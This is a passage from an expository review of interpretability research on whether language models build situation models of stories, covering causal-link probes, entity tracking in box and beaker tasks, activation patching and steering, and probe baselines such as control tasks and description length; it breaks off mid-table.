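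They tested the method on spatial layouts, family trees, metro maps, the order of mathematical variables, and people who follow or help one another. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the probe worked best around layers 12 to 15. The rank correlation between its output and the true structure (1 is perfect, 0 is no correlation) reached about 0.8 for whether items were related and 0.5 to 0.7 for the type of relation. Probes on an untrained copy of the network scored near zero, so the structure comes from training. Scores fell slightly with new wordings for the relations and more with new names, but stayed well above chance. The probe did much worse on larger structures. For metro maps and for people who follow or help one another, adding two items cut the score for the type of relation by more than half.

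None of the five domains is causal, and the texts state every direct relation. The prompts also instruct the model to work out the structure, although removing the prompts did only modest harm. Stories pose another problem because an effect often has several causes. In Ana's freezer, the melting required both the ice and the open door. If both causes must lie one step from the melting in the direction of the same "cause" arrow, they must occupy the same point, but they are two steps apart in the network. A polar probe could therefore represent a single causal chain exactly, but could only approximate a network in which causes converge. Diego-Simón and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for relations that link many items to many others, and gave "sibling of" no arrow for this reason.

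### Deciding which events are causally linked

A causal probe can learn only from its labels, which can define causation in different ways. Under the necessity test, an earlier event causes a later one if the later one would not have happened without it. Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, instead had annotators choose among three labels. An event is a direct cause of another if it is sufficient to produce it, as when someone drops a phone and the screen cracks. It enables the other if it creates the conditions for it without being sufficient, as when someone walks into a room and notices the people there. Otherwise, the events are labeled as not related.

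The two methods often agree that a link exists, but they don't always:

| Earlier event → later event | Necessity test | Three-way scheme |
|---|---|---|
| The ice melts → water runs onto the floor | Cause | Direct cause |
| Ana enters the kitchen → she finds the water | Cause | Enablement |
| Ana reads → water runs onto the floor | Depends on what else she would have done | Not related, unless the text connects them |
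| The ice melts on a night when a burst pipe also floods the kitchen → the floor gets wet | Not a cause, since the floor would be wet anyway | Direct cause |

Other definitions are looser. Sun, Chao and Li (2023), in *Event Causality Is Key to Computational Story Understanding*, also count an event as a cause if it makes another more likely. Their example is an affair that leads to a divorce, although some marriages survive affairs and others end for different reasons.

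Even within one project, the wording of the labelling instructions can affect which bridging inferences are labelled. Johnson and colleagues let human annotators use world knowledge to support a link, but they told the language models that labelled a larger dataset to require a dependency "traceable in the text". Ana's story never mentions melting, so a person could link the open door to the water, while a model that followed its instructions strictly would not.

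Human annotators disagree too. Annotators working with Johnson and colleagues had an agreement score of 0.61 on causal relations, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. *SemEval-2026 Task 12* (2026), which sorted pairs into no, moderate and strong causal relation, reports 0.51 on a similar scale. Some of a probe's apparent errors on such data will therefore be disagreements about the label. Researchers who write their own stories can avoid many of these disagreements by building the cause into the text.

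### A probe for the freezer

For *Do large language models and humans have similar behaviors in causal inference*, Hong, Ryzhova and colleagues (2023) wrote 21 stories about everyday activities in which an early event, such as getting cake decorations, makes a later one possible, such as adding star-shaped sprinkles. One version of each story states the early event, another negates it and a third omits it. The two events are about 74 words apart and share no words, and no other event in the story leads directly to the later one. Hong and colleagues used the stories to compare reading times with surprisal, but the design would also suit a probe.

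It needs one change for the freezer story, because if the versions differed only in whether the door was open or closed, the word "open" would always accompany a causal link. So suppose Ana's kitchen has a white freezer and a grey one, one full of ice and the other empty. Every version then continues with the same account of her evening and ends with water on the kitchen floor.

| Full of ice | Cause | Sentence about the doors | Did an open freezer door cause the water? |
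|---|---|---|---|
| White | Stated | She left the white door open and the grey door closed. | Yes |
| White | Negated | She left the white door closed and the grey door open. | No |
| Grey | Stated | She left the white door closed and the grey door open. | Yes |
| Grey | Negated | She left the white door open and the grey door closed. | No |
| Either | Omitted | She left the hall door open and the study door closed. | Possibly |

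The four stated and negated versions contain exactly the same words. The answer depends on whether the open door belongs to the freezer with the ice. No single fact determines it, because a white door is open in one "yes" story and one "no" story, and each location of the ice also occurs in one of each. A linear probe that only added up separate facts about the doors and the ice could get at most three of the four right, so the experimenter should report how often the probe gets all four right.

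The omitted versions have no definite label, so they should not be used to fit the probe. Applying the fitted probe to them would show whether the model's hidden states look more like those for a thawed freezer or those for an unexplained puddle.

The design still has to exclude several shortcuts:

- If "full" and "open" always occupy matching positions in their sentences when the answer is yes, a probe could rely on word order. Half of the stories should reverse the order of the doors.
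- A probe might detect that the ice melted without detecting any link to the water. In extra versions, the freezers could stand in a garage across the street while the water is still in the kitchen.
- A probe might work only for freezers. The test stories should include other causes, such as a closed drain under a running tap.
- The experimenter should take the hidden state at the end of the last sentence, before any question about the water can prompt the inference.

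Stories with and without causal links should also come from the same source, or the probe may learn only to tell the sources apart. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) probed Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, for three kinds of reasoning, taking the examples of each kind from a different test. The probe was 100% accurate. After they removed the information in the hidden states that was predictable from the source, the number of answer options and the length of the response, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. They conclude that the probe had detected only the format. But because each kind of reasoning came from its own test, removing the information predictable from the source would also have removed any real difference in reasoning. The experiment shows that the original accuracy was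 not evidence that the model represents the three kinds differently, but leaves open whether it does.

A further check is to train a classifier on the text alone. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), a probe identified which of six levels of thinking a question required with 90% accuracy, where guessing would give about 17%. A classifier using weighted word counts reached 73%, so the probe's lead over word counts was much smaller than its lead over guessing. *Structured but Silent* (2026) makes the comparison harder by using requests with misleading wording. Its probes on Llama 3.1 8B reached 79% on the property that the wording disguised, compared with about 62% for the stronger text-only classifiers. Measuring how much of the remaining accuracy comes from the probe's own learning is a separate problem that requires control tasks.

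### Changing the hidden state

Even a probe that passed all these checks would not show whether the model uses the information. Researchers commonly test this with three kinds of intervention.

Ablation removes part of the model's internal activity. A researcher can switch off an attention head, or remove a single direction from a hidden state. If **v** is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the new hidden state is:

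$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{v}$$

If removing **v** leaves "water" no more probable after the open door than after the closed one, the model's prediction depended on that direction. In Qwen2.5-7B, Ding and Zhang removed a direction that separates questions about whether one thing causes another from the same questions with cause and effect swapped. This shrank the difference between the model's predictions for the paired questions by 96%, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. The random comparison is important because any large enough change can disrupt a network.

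Activation patching replaces part of a model's activity on one text with its activity on another. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the procedure as three runs. In the freezer example, a researcher would run the model on the open-door story and save its hidden states, run it normally on the closed-door story, and then run it on the closed-door story again with one hidden state replaced by its counterpart from the first run. If "water" becomes about as probable as it was with the open door, that hidden state carries enough information to change the prediction.

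Patching can also reveal what kind of information a hidden state contains. In one experiment by Prakash and colleagues, the correct answer was "coffee" for the original story and "tea" for a second story. Copying the last token's hidden state from the second story changed the answer to "tea", but only beyond layer 56. Between layers 34 and 52, the same operation produced "beer", which was the answer to neither story. At those layers, the copied state apparently identified the drink by its place in the story, and the model answered with the drink at that place in the original. A probe for the drink's name would have missed this.

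Steering adds a vector **v** to the hidden state **h**, giving **h** + α**v**, where α sets the strength. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) explains that researchers often build the vector from the difference between hidden states under two contrasting conditions. Diego-Simón and colleagues steered with the arrows from their polar probe. In the middle layers, adding an arrow made the correct answer to a question about the relations more probable, and subtracting it made that answer less probable. Such a result shows that a direction can influence the output. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that steering may bypass the computation that normally produces the feature. And when Sahoo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B between kinds of reasoning, the effect was not reliably larger than that of random vectors of the same size.

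Patching and ablation can give conflicting results even when a researcher does both correctly. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) traces one such conflict to redundancy. Suppose a model stores two records of the open freezer door, either of which is enough to make "water" more probable. Patching one record into the closed-door story would change the prediction, but ablating one in the open-door story would not, because the other would remain.

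## Do language models track where people and things are as a story unfolds?

Entity tracking means correctly updating the state or location of each person and thing as events change it. This is only a small part of what a situation model does, but it is easier to test than understanding a character's motives or what caused an event, because a question about where something is usually has one right answer.

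### Seven beakers

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked for this kind of information in BART and T5. Both models have an encoder that reads a whole text and a decoder that writes a continuation. One set of texts described seven beakers of coloured liquid and gave instructions to pour, drain or mix them. The researchers trained the models to predict the next instruction, froze them, and fitted a linear probe to read each beaker's current contents from the hidden states of the words that first described it. This can work because the encoder's attention runs in both directions, so the hidden states for an early description can reflect a later instruction.

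The probe was right about roughly 75% of the beakers in both models. When it read the description of the wrong beaker, it did barely better than always guessing the most common contents. Li, Nye and Andreas also took a text that empties the first beaker and replaced the hidden states for its description of the second beaker with those from a text that empties the second. After this edit, 75% of the instructions T5 wrote made sense with both beakers empty, compared with 38% and 29% for the two unedited texts.

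Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, checked which beakers the probe got right. Each instruction changes at most two of the seven beakers, so 62.7% were still as the text first described them. Another 24.9% had started with liquid and ended up empty, which a reader can often tell from an instruction like "drain the fourth beaker" without knowing what the beaker held. The probe was 86.8% accurate on these easy cases, which made up 87.6% of the total, but 3.1% accurate on the rest, where the answer depends on combining the initial contents with later instructions.

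The 75% figure is therefore very weak evidence of updating. The hard cases also require some arithmetic and knowledge of how colours mix, so the models may have failed at those rather than at tracking. The editing experiment is still evidence that the hidden states affect what the models write, but it involved only emptied beakers, which are among the easy cases.

### Seven boxes

Kim and Schuster designed a task without these shortcuts. A text lists the contents of seven boxes, describes up to 12 changes, and stops partway through a sentence about one of the boxes. A shortened example looks like this:

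> The hat is in Box 1, the cup is in Box 2, the lamp and the key are in Box 3. Put the ring into Box 1. Remove the key from Box 3. Move the cup from Box 2 to Box 1. Box 1 contains

The answer is the hat, the ring and the cup. No object typically belongs in a particular box, so general knowledge doesn't help, and no instruction empties a box outright. Kim and Schuster asked about every box after every change and reported accuracy separately according to how many changes had affected the box. For a box that hadn't changed, a model could answer correctly by copying the opening description.

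Most of the models tested, including GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and the much smaller Flan-T5 models, seemed mainly to repeat a box's initial contents. Only text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, consistently beat a baseline that guessed from the objects mentioned alongside the box. It listed the exact contents in more than a quarter of cases even after seven changes to the same box.

The GPT-3.5 models had trained on large amounts of computer code, and even the one without training on human feedback did better than the GPT-3 models. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) extended the comparison to open-weight models and again found a benefit from code. Kim and Schuster speculate that code gives a model practice at tracking, because following a program requires knowing the current value of each variable. But T5, which had trained mainly on ordinary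 text, became nearly perfect at the basic task after they trained it on examples. The same network trained from random starting values did not, so T5 must have learned something useful from ordinary text.

### Connecting an object to its box

Before a model can update a box's contents, it has to match each object to the right box, a step called binding. In short texts, models do this largely by position. The model uses the question to find a marker for a position in the list, such as second, and then uses the marker to retrieve the item there. In Prakash and colleagues' stories about drinks, for example, copying a hidden state from one story into another made the model produce the drink at the matching place in the story that received it.

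*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested whether this works for longer lists. In a simplified version of the experiment, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the model is asked what Tim loves. In a second text, the names and foods are reshuffled so that Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is about Ann. The researchers copied the last token's hidden state from the second text into the first. If that state held Ann's position, the model should now answer "jam", the second food in the first text. If it held her name, the answer should be "ale", and if it pointed directly to the food, "pie".

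In longer lists, with 20 groups of three linked items each, position determined the answer near the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the other answers were items close to the right position. Models compensated by also using the name and the direct pointer. The pattern held across nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

However, the facts in these lists never change (Ann always loves ale), so a model could be excellent at binding and still treat the key as being in Box 3 after someone has taken it out.

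### Updating the boxes

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang et al., 2026) examined what happens inside models during the box task, which has three operations. PUT adds a new object to a box, REMOVE takes an object out, and MOVE transfers one between boxes. Most of the results come from CodeLlama-13B, a version of Meta's Llama 2 with extra training on code, and the researchers repeated several analyses on Llama-3.1-70B.

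If a model kept a running record of all seven boxes, the record should be available when the text reaches "Box 1 contains the". Tang and colleagues fitted three sets of linear probes to the hidden state at that last "the", with one probe in each set for each of the 100 possible objects:

- The global probes predicted which of the seven boxes held the object, if any.
- The local probes predicted whether the object was in the box that the sentence asked about.
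- The mention probes predicted only whether the object had appeared in the text.

Most of the 100 objects never appear in a given text, so a probe could score well by always answering "not present". Tang and colleagues also calculated accuracy for mentioned objects only. By this measure, the global probes stayed below 0.3 (chance is about 0.12), while the local probes reached nearly 0.9 (chance is about 0.5). The mention probes also did well. At the end of the text, the hidden state reflected which objects had appeared and which were probably in Box 1, but contained little that a linear probe could use to place the others. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

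The 0.9 accuracy overstates how well the probes identified a box's contents, because most mentioned objects aren't in the queried box and a probe that usually answers "no" will usually be right. The local probes found 63% of the objects in the box, and 57% of the objects they placed there were correct. Tang and colleagues also probed the box number in each operation, to test whether the model had already computed that box's contents. Accuracy was 88%, almost the same as at the end, but the probes found only 29% of the objects in the box, and only 13% of those they placed there were correct. A box's contents were much easier to decode once the text reached the query about that box.

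Tang and colleagues found no sign that the models work through the changes in order after reaching the question, with early layers applying the first change and later layers the next. If they did, probes for the contents before the final change should work best in earlier layers than probes for the final contents. Instead, the earlier contents were harder to read, and probes recovered them best in about the same layers as the final contents. The models apparently gathered the relevant operations in parallel. Other researchers trained small transformers on abstract puzzles about reordering items and found that they do combine steps across layers. Tang and colleagues suspect that their models don't because each operation names the object it affects, which makes a simpler method possible.

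There are two reasons to be cautious about concluding that models keep no running record. First, these tests gave the models no worked examples. Without them, CodeLlama-13B listed the exact contents of a non-empty box only 12.6% of the time after one change to it. Llama-3.1-70B scored 28.8% with empty boxes included, but 91.3% when given two worked examples first, and it might represent the boxes differently when it performs that well. Second, linear probes can miss information that other methods recover. In *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026), a linear probe got 42.0% of object locations right on stories about people carrying objects between rooms, while decoders that did some of the updating themselves got 98% to 99.6%.

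### What happens when something is removed

The model processed PUT much like the opening description. Some of the attention heads involved were different, but they similarly bound an object to a box, and the model passed on the object's position in the same form. However, it often failed to combine the opening description with the PUT operation. When Box 1 started with a hat and gained a ring, CodeLlama-13B often listed the hat or the ring, but rarely both.

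Tang and colleagues found a stranger pattern for REMOVE when they compared the model's score for an object with and without a sentence removing it. Mentioning a removal raised the scores of most objects in the text, perhaps because it made clear that the next word should be an object. The removed object's score rose less, so it fell behind the others. This also happened, to a lesser degree, when the sentence removed something from a box that the question didn't ask about.

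Tang and colleagues then looked for a record of the removal. Probes could tell that an object had left a particular box from the hidden state at either the object's name or the box number. To see which the model used, they erased the information the probes relied on, in one place at a time. Erasing it at the box number made no difference, but erasing it at the object's name in an early layer brought the object back into the model's answer. The model was therefore using a tag on the object that meant roughly "don't mention this" and wasn't tied to a particular box. The record at the box number, which could have linked the removal to the right box, faded as the text grew longer. MOVE also puts a removal tag on the object, and it adds a new binding to the destination.

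In the original task this shortcut is harmless because each object exists only once. If the key has left Box 3 and nobody puts it back, it isn't in any other box either. Tang and colleagues expected the shortcut to fail in other situations, and wrote 300 texts for each of three kinds of situation. They also tried to repair the failures by erasing the tag. The table gives the results, using the best layer for each repair.

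| Situation | Correct answer | Object wrongly left out: CodeLlama-13B | Object wrongly left out: Llama-3.1-70B | Failures repaired: CodeLlama-13B | Failures repaired: Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove it from Box 0 | Box 3 still has the hat | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each have a pill, and someone removes the one in Box 0 | Box 3 still has a pill | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
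| Someone removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | Box 0 has the peach | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The pills are the most convincing case. The hat is harder to interpret because the instruction doesn't fit the description. A person might reasonably decide that "Box 0" was a mistake and that the hat is gone. The study has no human answers for comparison. With the peach, the larger model hardly ever fails, so its 50% repair rate comes from only a handful of texts. The low repair rate for CodeLlama-13B makes sense, because a model without the tag still has to work out that the peach went into Box 0 after leaving Box 1.

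The researchers could predict these failures from the model's internal workings and then undo many of them, which is good evidence that the tag is real. The tag isn't the whole explanation, since Llama-3.1-70B keeps the second pill in most cases. Tang and colleagues found signs that models also have a way of removing an object from a specific box, but in the models they examined it was too weak to override the tag.

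### Stories that people can read

Kim and Schuster acknowledge that most people couldn't keep track of seven numbered boxes in their heads. They argue that a fair comparison between people and transformers would let people reread the text, since a transformer can attend to all of it.

Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, instead wrote short stories in which someone tidies a room. At the easiest of five levels, the character puts one object in one place. The fourth level has three objects and three locations, and the fifth has four of each. Explicit questions asked for an object's final location. For implicit questions, people chose between two options, while the researchers checked whether a model gave a higher probability to a correct continuation of the story than to an incorrect one.

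They recruited 48 people, who had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. After excluding anyone who scored below 50% on a task, they found average accuracy of 75.3% on the explicit questions and 79.3% on the implicit ones. On the explicit questions, accuracy fell from 87.2% at the first level, which had only one object and one place to remember, to 65.0% at the fourth, the highest that people attempted. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no reliable difference, so the decline seems to come from having more to track rather than from forgetting earlier sentences. Since people made mistakes even at the first level, some of their errors probably reflect time pressure, inattention, or the good-enough reading that psychologists have found elsewhere.

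In the Pythia family, accuracy on the implicit task rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion, reaching the human level at 410 million. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were close to perfect on both kinds of question at every level. The smaller models matched humans only at choosing between two continuations, and models without instruction training did no better than chance on the explicit questions. In the OLMo 2 family, instruction training raised explicit scores by as much as 52 percentage points without improving implicit ones, so it may have taught the models more about answering questions than about tracking people and things.

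To test whether the models relied on knowing where people usually keep things, Drożdż and Heilbron replaced the ordinary objects with made-up words, such as "gallel" for "wallet", and with absurd substitutes, such as a volcano or happiness. Accuracy changed by no more than three percentage points, although the models gave the altered stories far lower probabilities. The models could still locate objects with made-up names, so they weren't relying on what they had read about those objects.

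### Would the last mentioned location be enough?

The made-up words don't rule out another shortcut. A model could find the wallet by looking for the last place the story gives for it and ignoring everything else. This rule gives the right answer in all 22 example stories that Drożdż and Heilbron include with their paper, because the stories always state where an object ends up. If Sophia moves a key from the basket to the box, "box" is the last location linked to the key.

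A cruder rule, choosing the last location in the whole story, would get only six of the 11 explicit examples right, so the models have to connect each object with its own location. This is called binding, and it isn't trivial, but the models don't have to work out any location that the text leaves unstated. The implicit task can be even easier, because in three of its 11 examples the wrong continuation takes the object from a container that doesn't appear in the story.

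This may explain much of the difference between the two lines of research. Kim and Schuster ask what is in a box, so a model has to find every object that was put in and leave out those that were removed. Drożdż and Heilbron ask where an object is, and one sentence contains the answer. They attribute the difference mainly to the artificial, program-like style of the box task. Style may well contribute, but they changed the question along with it, so their results can't separate the effects of the two changes. Their results also don't show that small models can track objects without training on code, because the training data for both Pythia and OLMo 2 included code.

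The shortcut might be even simpler in other materials. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* also uses stories about moved objects, but varies the order in which the two locations appear. If Marta moves the wine "into the fridge from the garage", the last location in the sentence is not where the wine ends up. The paper reports that OLMo 2 13B was still good at identifying where an object was at the start and end of the story. The model must therefore use the meanings of "into" and "from", or something equivalent.

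A better test would use an object that moves without being mentioned. If Ana leaves her keys in a coat and then hangs the coat in the hall, a reader has to infer that the keys are now in the hall. Kim and Schuster tried something similar with instructions to move the contents of one box to another without naming them. The GPT-3.5 model did better than their baseline, but its advantage shrank quickly as the number of changes grew. After training on such examples, T5 made almost all its mistakes on instructions that depended on what was already in a box. Both models are old by late-2026 standards, but unlike the tidying stories, this kind of story distinguishes updating an object's location from looking up its last mention.

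### Does an answer assembled on request count?

If a language model correctly works out what is in Box 1, but only when asked about Box 1, does it have a situation model of the boxes?

Readers soon forget the exact wording of a story, so they have to carry forward some idea of how things stand. A transformer doesn't have this problem because it still has the whole text. If a text describes seven boxes but only ever includes questions about one, keeping track of all seven would be wasted effort.

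Those hidden states also contain more than a copy of the words. In Prakash and colleagues' stories, Llama-3-70B-Instruct linked each drink to a character and a container before any question appeared. When a story added that one character could see what another was doing, the model formed a marker for that relationship. When later asked what the first character believed, it used the marker to retrieve what the second had done.

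People may do something similar. On the resonance account, Mary's diet comes back to mind only when readers reach the word "cheeseburger". If having a situation model required every fact to be worked out and active all the time, human readers wouldn't have one either.

One argument against language models having situation models is that their hidden states seem to record events without their consequences. After someone removes a pill from Box 0, Tang and colleagues could find a record of the removal but little sign of what the box now contained. Such a record is closer to a textbase than to a situation model. This might not matter if the model always worked out the consequences correctly when it answered. But when CodeLlama-13B leaves out the pill in Box 3 because someone took a different pill from Box 0, its answer contradicts the text. Someone imagining two boxes with a pill in each would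 be unlikely to make that mistake.

Separate retrievals can also produce inconsistent answers. OLMo 2 13B was good at reporting where an object started and ended, but when asked who first put it in its original location, it did poorly and tended to name the character who moved it later. When asked where that second character thinks the object is, it favoured the original location, although this character had just moved the object. A single coherent representation of the scene should have given consistent answers to all these questions.

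Working out what a box contains only when the question comes also gets harder as stories get longer. The model has to combine everything that has happened to the box, whereas a running record needs only one change per event. Even with worked examples, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 91.3% after one change to 57.3% after seven. Having the whole text available clearly isn't enough to keep accuracy high, but this doesn't prove that a running record would have prevented the decline, since people also do worse when they have more to track.

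Whether a model's answer follows from the situation seems more important than when the model works it out. If a model gave the right contents for any box after any sequence of events, and used them to predict what came next, it would be odd to deny that it represented the situation just because it worked out the contents only after the question. CodeLlama-13B falls well short of that. Llama-3.1-70B comes closer. It almost always locates the peach that someone took out and put back, but it still misses the second pill about a quarter of the time. Both models can work out the situation to some extent, and both rely partly on a rule that happens to work when every object is unique.

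A model that reasons in writing can also list the contents of the boxes after each change. Tang and colleagues suggest that this helps because the model then has to preserve its tags over less text. Such a model does keep a running record of the situation, but in the text it has written.

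## How much of what a probe recovers is supplied by the probe?

A powerful enough probe can track the objects in a story by itself. If a language model's hidden states preserved only the words of the story, the probe could use those words to compute where each object ended up. Its accuracy would be high even though the language model had tracked nothing.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) compares probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. Earlier researchers had compared probes to thermometers, which only take a reading. Linear probes are closer to thermometers because they only compute a weighted sum, which can't follow a series of moves in a story. But they can also miss information that the model encodes, so researchers often use more powerful probes, and then need to know how much those probes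 contribute to the result.

### Two simple baselines

The most basic comparison is the majority baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. If nine out of ten doors end up closed, a probe that predicts whether a door is closed has to beat 90%.

Another baseline is a network that has never trained on language. Random weights still mix the words of a text into each hidden state, and a probe can often recover them. Hewitt and Liang tested this with ELMo, an older type of language model from 2018 that processes words one at a time. They passed ELMo's word vectors through a similar network with random weights, then trained probes to identify each word's part of speech. A linear probe was 96.3% accurate on the untrained network, 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second. The probe was therefore almost as accurate when the network had learned nothing about how words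 combine.

Probes for relations can easily beat this baseline. The polar probe, for example, scored near zero on an untrained copy of Llama, so training mattered. But the trained model might only be better at carrying information about the relevant words forward to the token the probe reads.

### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure what a probe can learn on its own. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. Because the tags are random, a language model would not learn them from text. A probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

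Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the control task. The table gives results for ELMo's first layer. The two larger probes are small neural networks with one layer of hidden units between the input and the answer.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
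| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with the largest network raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. The extra capacity mostly helped the probe memorise, so its slightly higher accuracy on the real tags is poor evidence about ELMo.

Selectivity can also change how a trained model compares with an untrained one. With the largest probe, ELMo's second layer scored 97.0% and the untrained network scored 97.1%, but selectivity was 8.8 for ELMo and 1.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang concluded that probes on ELMo relied less on recognising individual words.

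A control task for stories might assign each object a random room that stays the same across all stories, so that the key is always labelled "in the kitchen" whatever happens to it. This would reveal a probe that memorises labels, but not one that infers locations from events. Suppose a probe has a built-in rule that a carried object moves with the person carrying it. The rule would help a great deal with the real locations and not at all with the random ones, so the probe could have excellent selectivity while doing all the tracking itself.

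Control tasks have other problems too. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) ask why a good probe should be bad at memorising, since learning a language involves memorising many words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe. Its method, which uses prompts instead of a separate classifier, scored 74.48% on random tags and had the lowest selectivity of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested that it reflected the model best. The language model itself may make random labels easier to learn.

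### The cost of sending the labels

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of effort. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure that effort as the minimum number of bits that someone with both the hidden states and the labels needs to send the labels to someone who has only the hidden states.

One method is the online code, in which Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block without any help from a probe. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on that block and use the predictions to compress the next one, retraining after each block. If there are *K* possible labels, *m* blocks and *n* examples in the first block, the total length in bits is:

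$$L = n \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{m} \text{surprisal of the labels in block } j$$

A probe trained on all the earlier blocks predicts each block's labels from the hidden states, and these predictions determine the block's surprisal. A label takes few bits to encode if the probe gives it a high probability.

Suppose Alice wants to send a message labeling the door in each of 1,000 stories as open or closed. Without a probe, each label takes 1 bit. A probe that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 reduces this to about 0.15 bits. If the probe gets that good after 50 stories, the whole message takes about 194 bits (50 for the first 50 stories and 144 for the rest). If it needs 500 stories, the message takes about 576 bits, even though the final probe is equally accurate.

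On ELMo's word vectors, before any context, Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). But the online code took 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. A second method, which directly counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, gave 267 and 163 kilobits. Both codes were shorter for the real tags, which shows that they were easier to learn despite the probe's lower accuracy on them.

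Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a version whose upper layers had random weights. One of their tasks was deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, which is close to what a reader does when following a story. On the first layer, the trained model was only slightly more accurate (92.9% compared with 90.7%), but its online code was much shorter (51 kilobits compared with 65). On the second layer, the trained model's online code was again shorter, but its other code was slightly longer than the random model's. Description length is more informative than accuracy, but it still depends on how a researcher measures it.

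The answer also depends on assumptions about the probe. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) point out that researchers have to decide in advance which probes count as simple, and that this choice can favour almost any probe. They also show that simplicity isn't enough, because researchers who used only the simplest probes would have to conclude that a bare list of word identities contains more grammar than BERT's hidden states.

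Alice and Bob agree on the form of the probe before they start, so a rule built into it adds nothing to the description length. This is a further problem for stories, because neither selectivity nor description length would penalise a probe with a built-in rule that footballs move with the people who carry them.

### No more information than the text

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues also raised a more fundamental objection. A model computes its hidden states entirely from the text, so the hidden states can't contain any information about a label that the text doesn't. If *T* is the label, *S* the text and *R* the hidden states, then:

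$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) \le I(T;S)$$

*H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains once the hidden states are known, and the mutual information *I* is the difference between these uncertainties. If different texts always produce different hidden states, someone with unlimited computing power could recover the text from the hidden states, and the two sides are equal. Pimentel and colleagues argue that this assumption is mild, although they ignore computer rounding.

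The hidden states for Ana's story would therefore contain exactly as much information about the melted ice as her three sentences do, whether or not the model had understood them. On this view, a perfect probe measures only how much information the text contains about the label, not anything about the model. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers who want to measure information should use the most accurate probe available, because a less accurate one only gives a worse estimate.

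Using powerful probes, Pimentel and colleagues found that BERT provided more information about parts of speech than context-free word vectors in only five of 11 languages. In some languages it seemed to provide less, which is impossible under the theory, because a probe with limited training data can't extract all the information present. They therefore recommend studying how easy information is to extract.

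Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had already proposed a way to measure this. Their example is an encrypted message. In principle it contains all the information in the original, but it is useless to anyone who can't break the code. Decrypting it adds no information in the usual sense, but makes the information usable. Their measure limits the reader to a family of predictors 𝒱, such as all linear probes:

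$$I_{\mathcal V}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal V}(T) - H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid R)$$

*H*_𝒱 is the lowest average surprisal that any predictor in the family can achieve. Unlike ordinary information, the information that the family can extract can increase as a network processes a text. If a linear probe can't recover the fact that the ice melted from the word vectors but can recover it from layer 15, the first 15 layers did some of the computation needed to establish that fact.

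The amount of training data also affects what a probe recovers. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, extended the approach to probes with limited data. They found that with very few examples, a probe that used BERT did worse than one that ignored the text and relied on how common each label was. Experiments on stories often have only a few dozen or a few hundred examples, so a probe might fail because it has too little data.

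A better question is whether a particular kind of probe can extract a property more easily from a model's hidden states than from the original words. To answer it, researchers need to test that kind of probe on each.

### Following a football

Liu did this for a task in which people carry objects between rooms. The stories come from bAbI, a set of short artificial texts for testing reasoning. The stories involve four people, three objects and six rooms, and a program computes where everything is after each sentence. Liu ran them through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and took one hidden state from layer 14 at the end of each sentence.

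Some decoders predicted each object's location directly. Others made two simpler predictions, where each person was and who held each object, and combined them using a fixed rule:

$$\text{location of object after sentence } t = \begin{cases} \text{its holder's location after sentence } t & \text{if someone holds it} \\ \text{its own location after sentence } t-1 & \text{if nobody does} \end{cases}$$

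In this example, the decoder predicts the middle two columns and the rule fills in the last:

| Sentence | Mary's location | Football's holder | Football's location |
|---|---|---|---|
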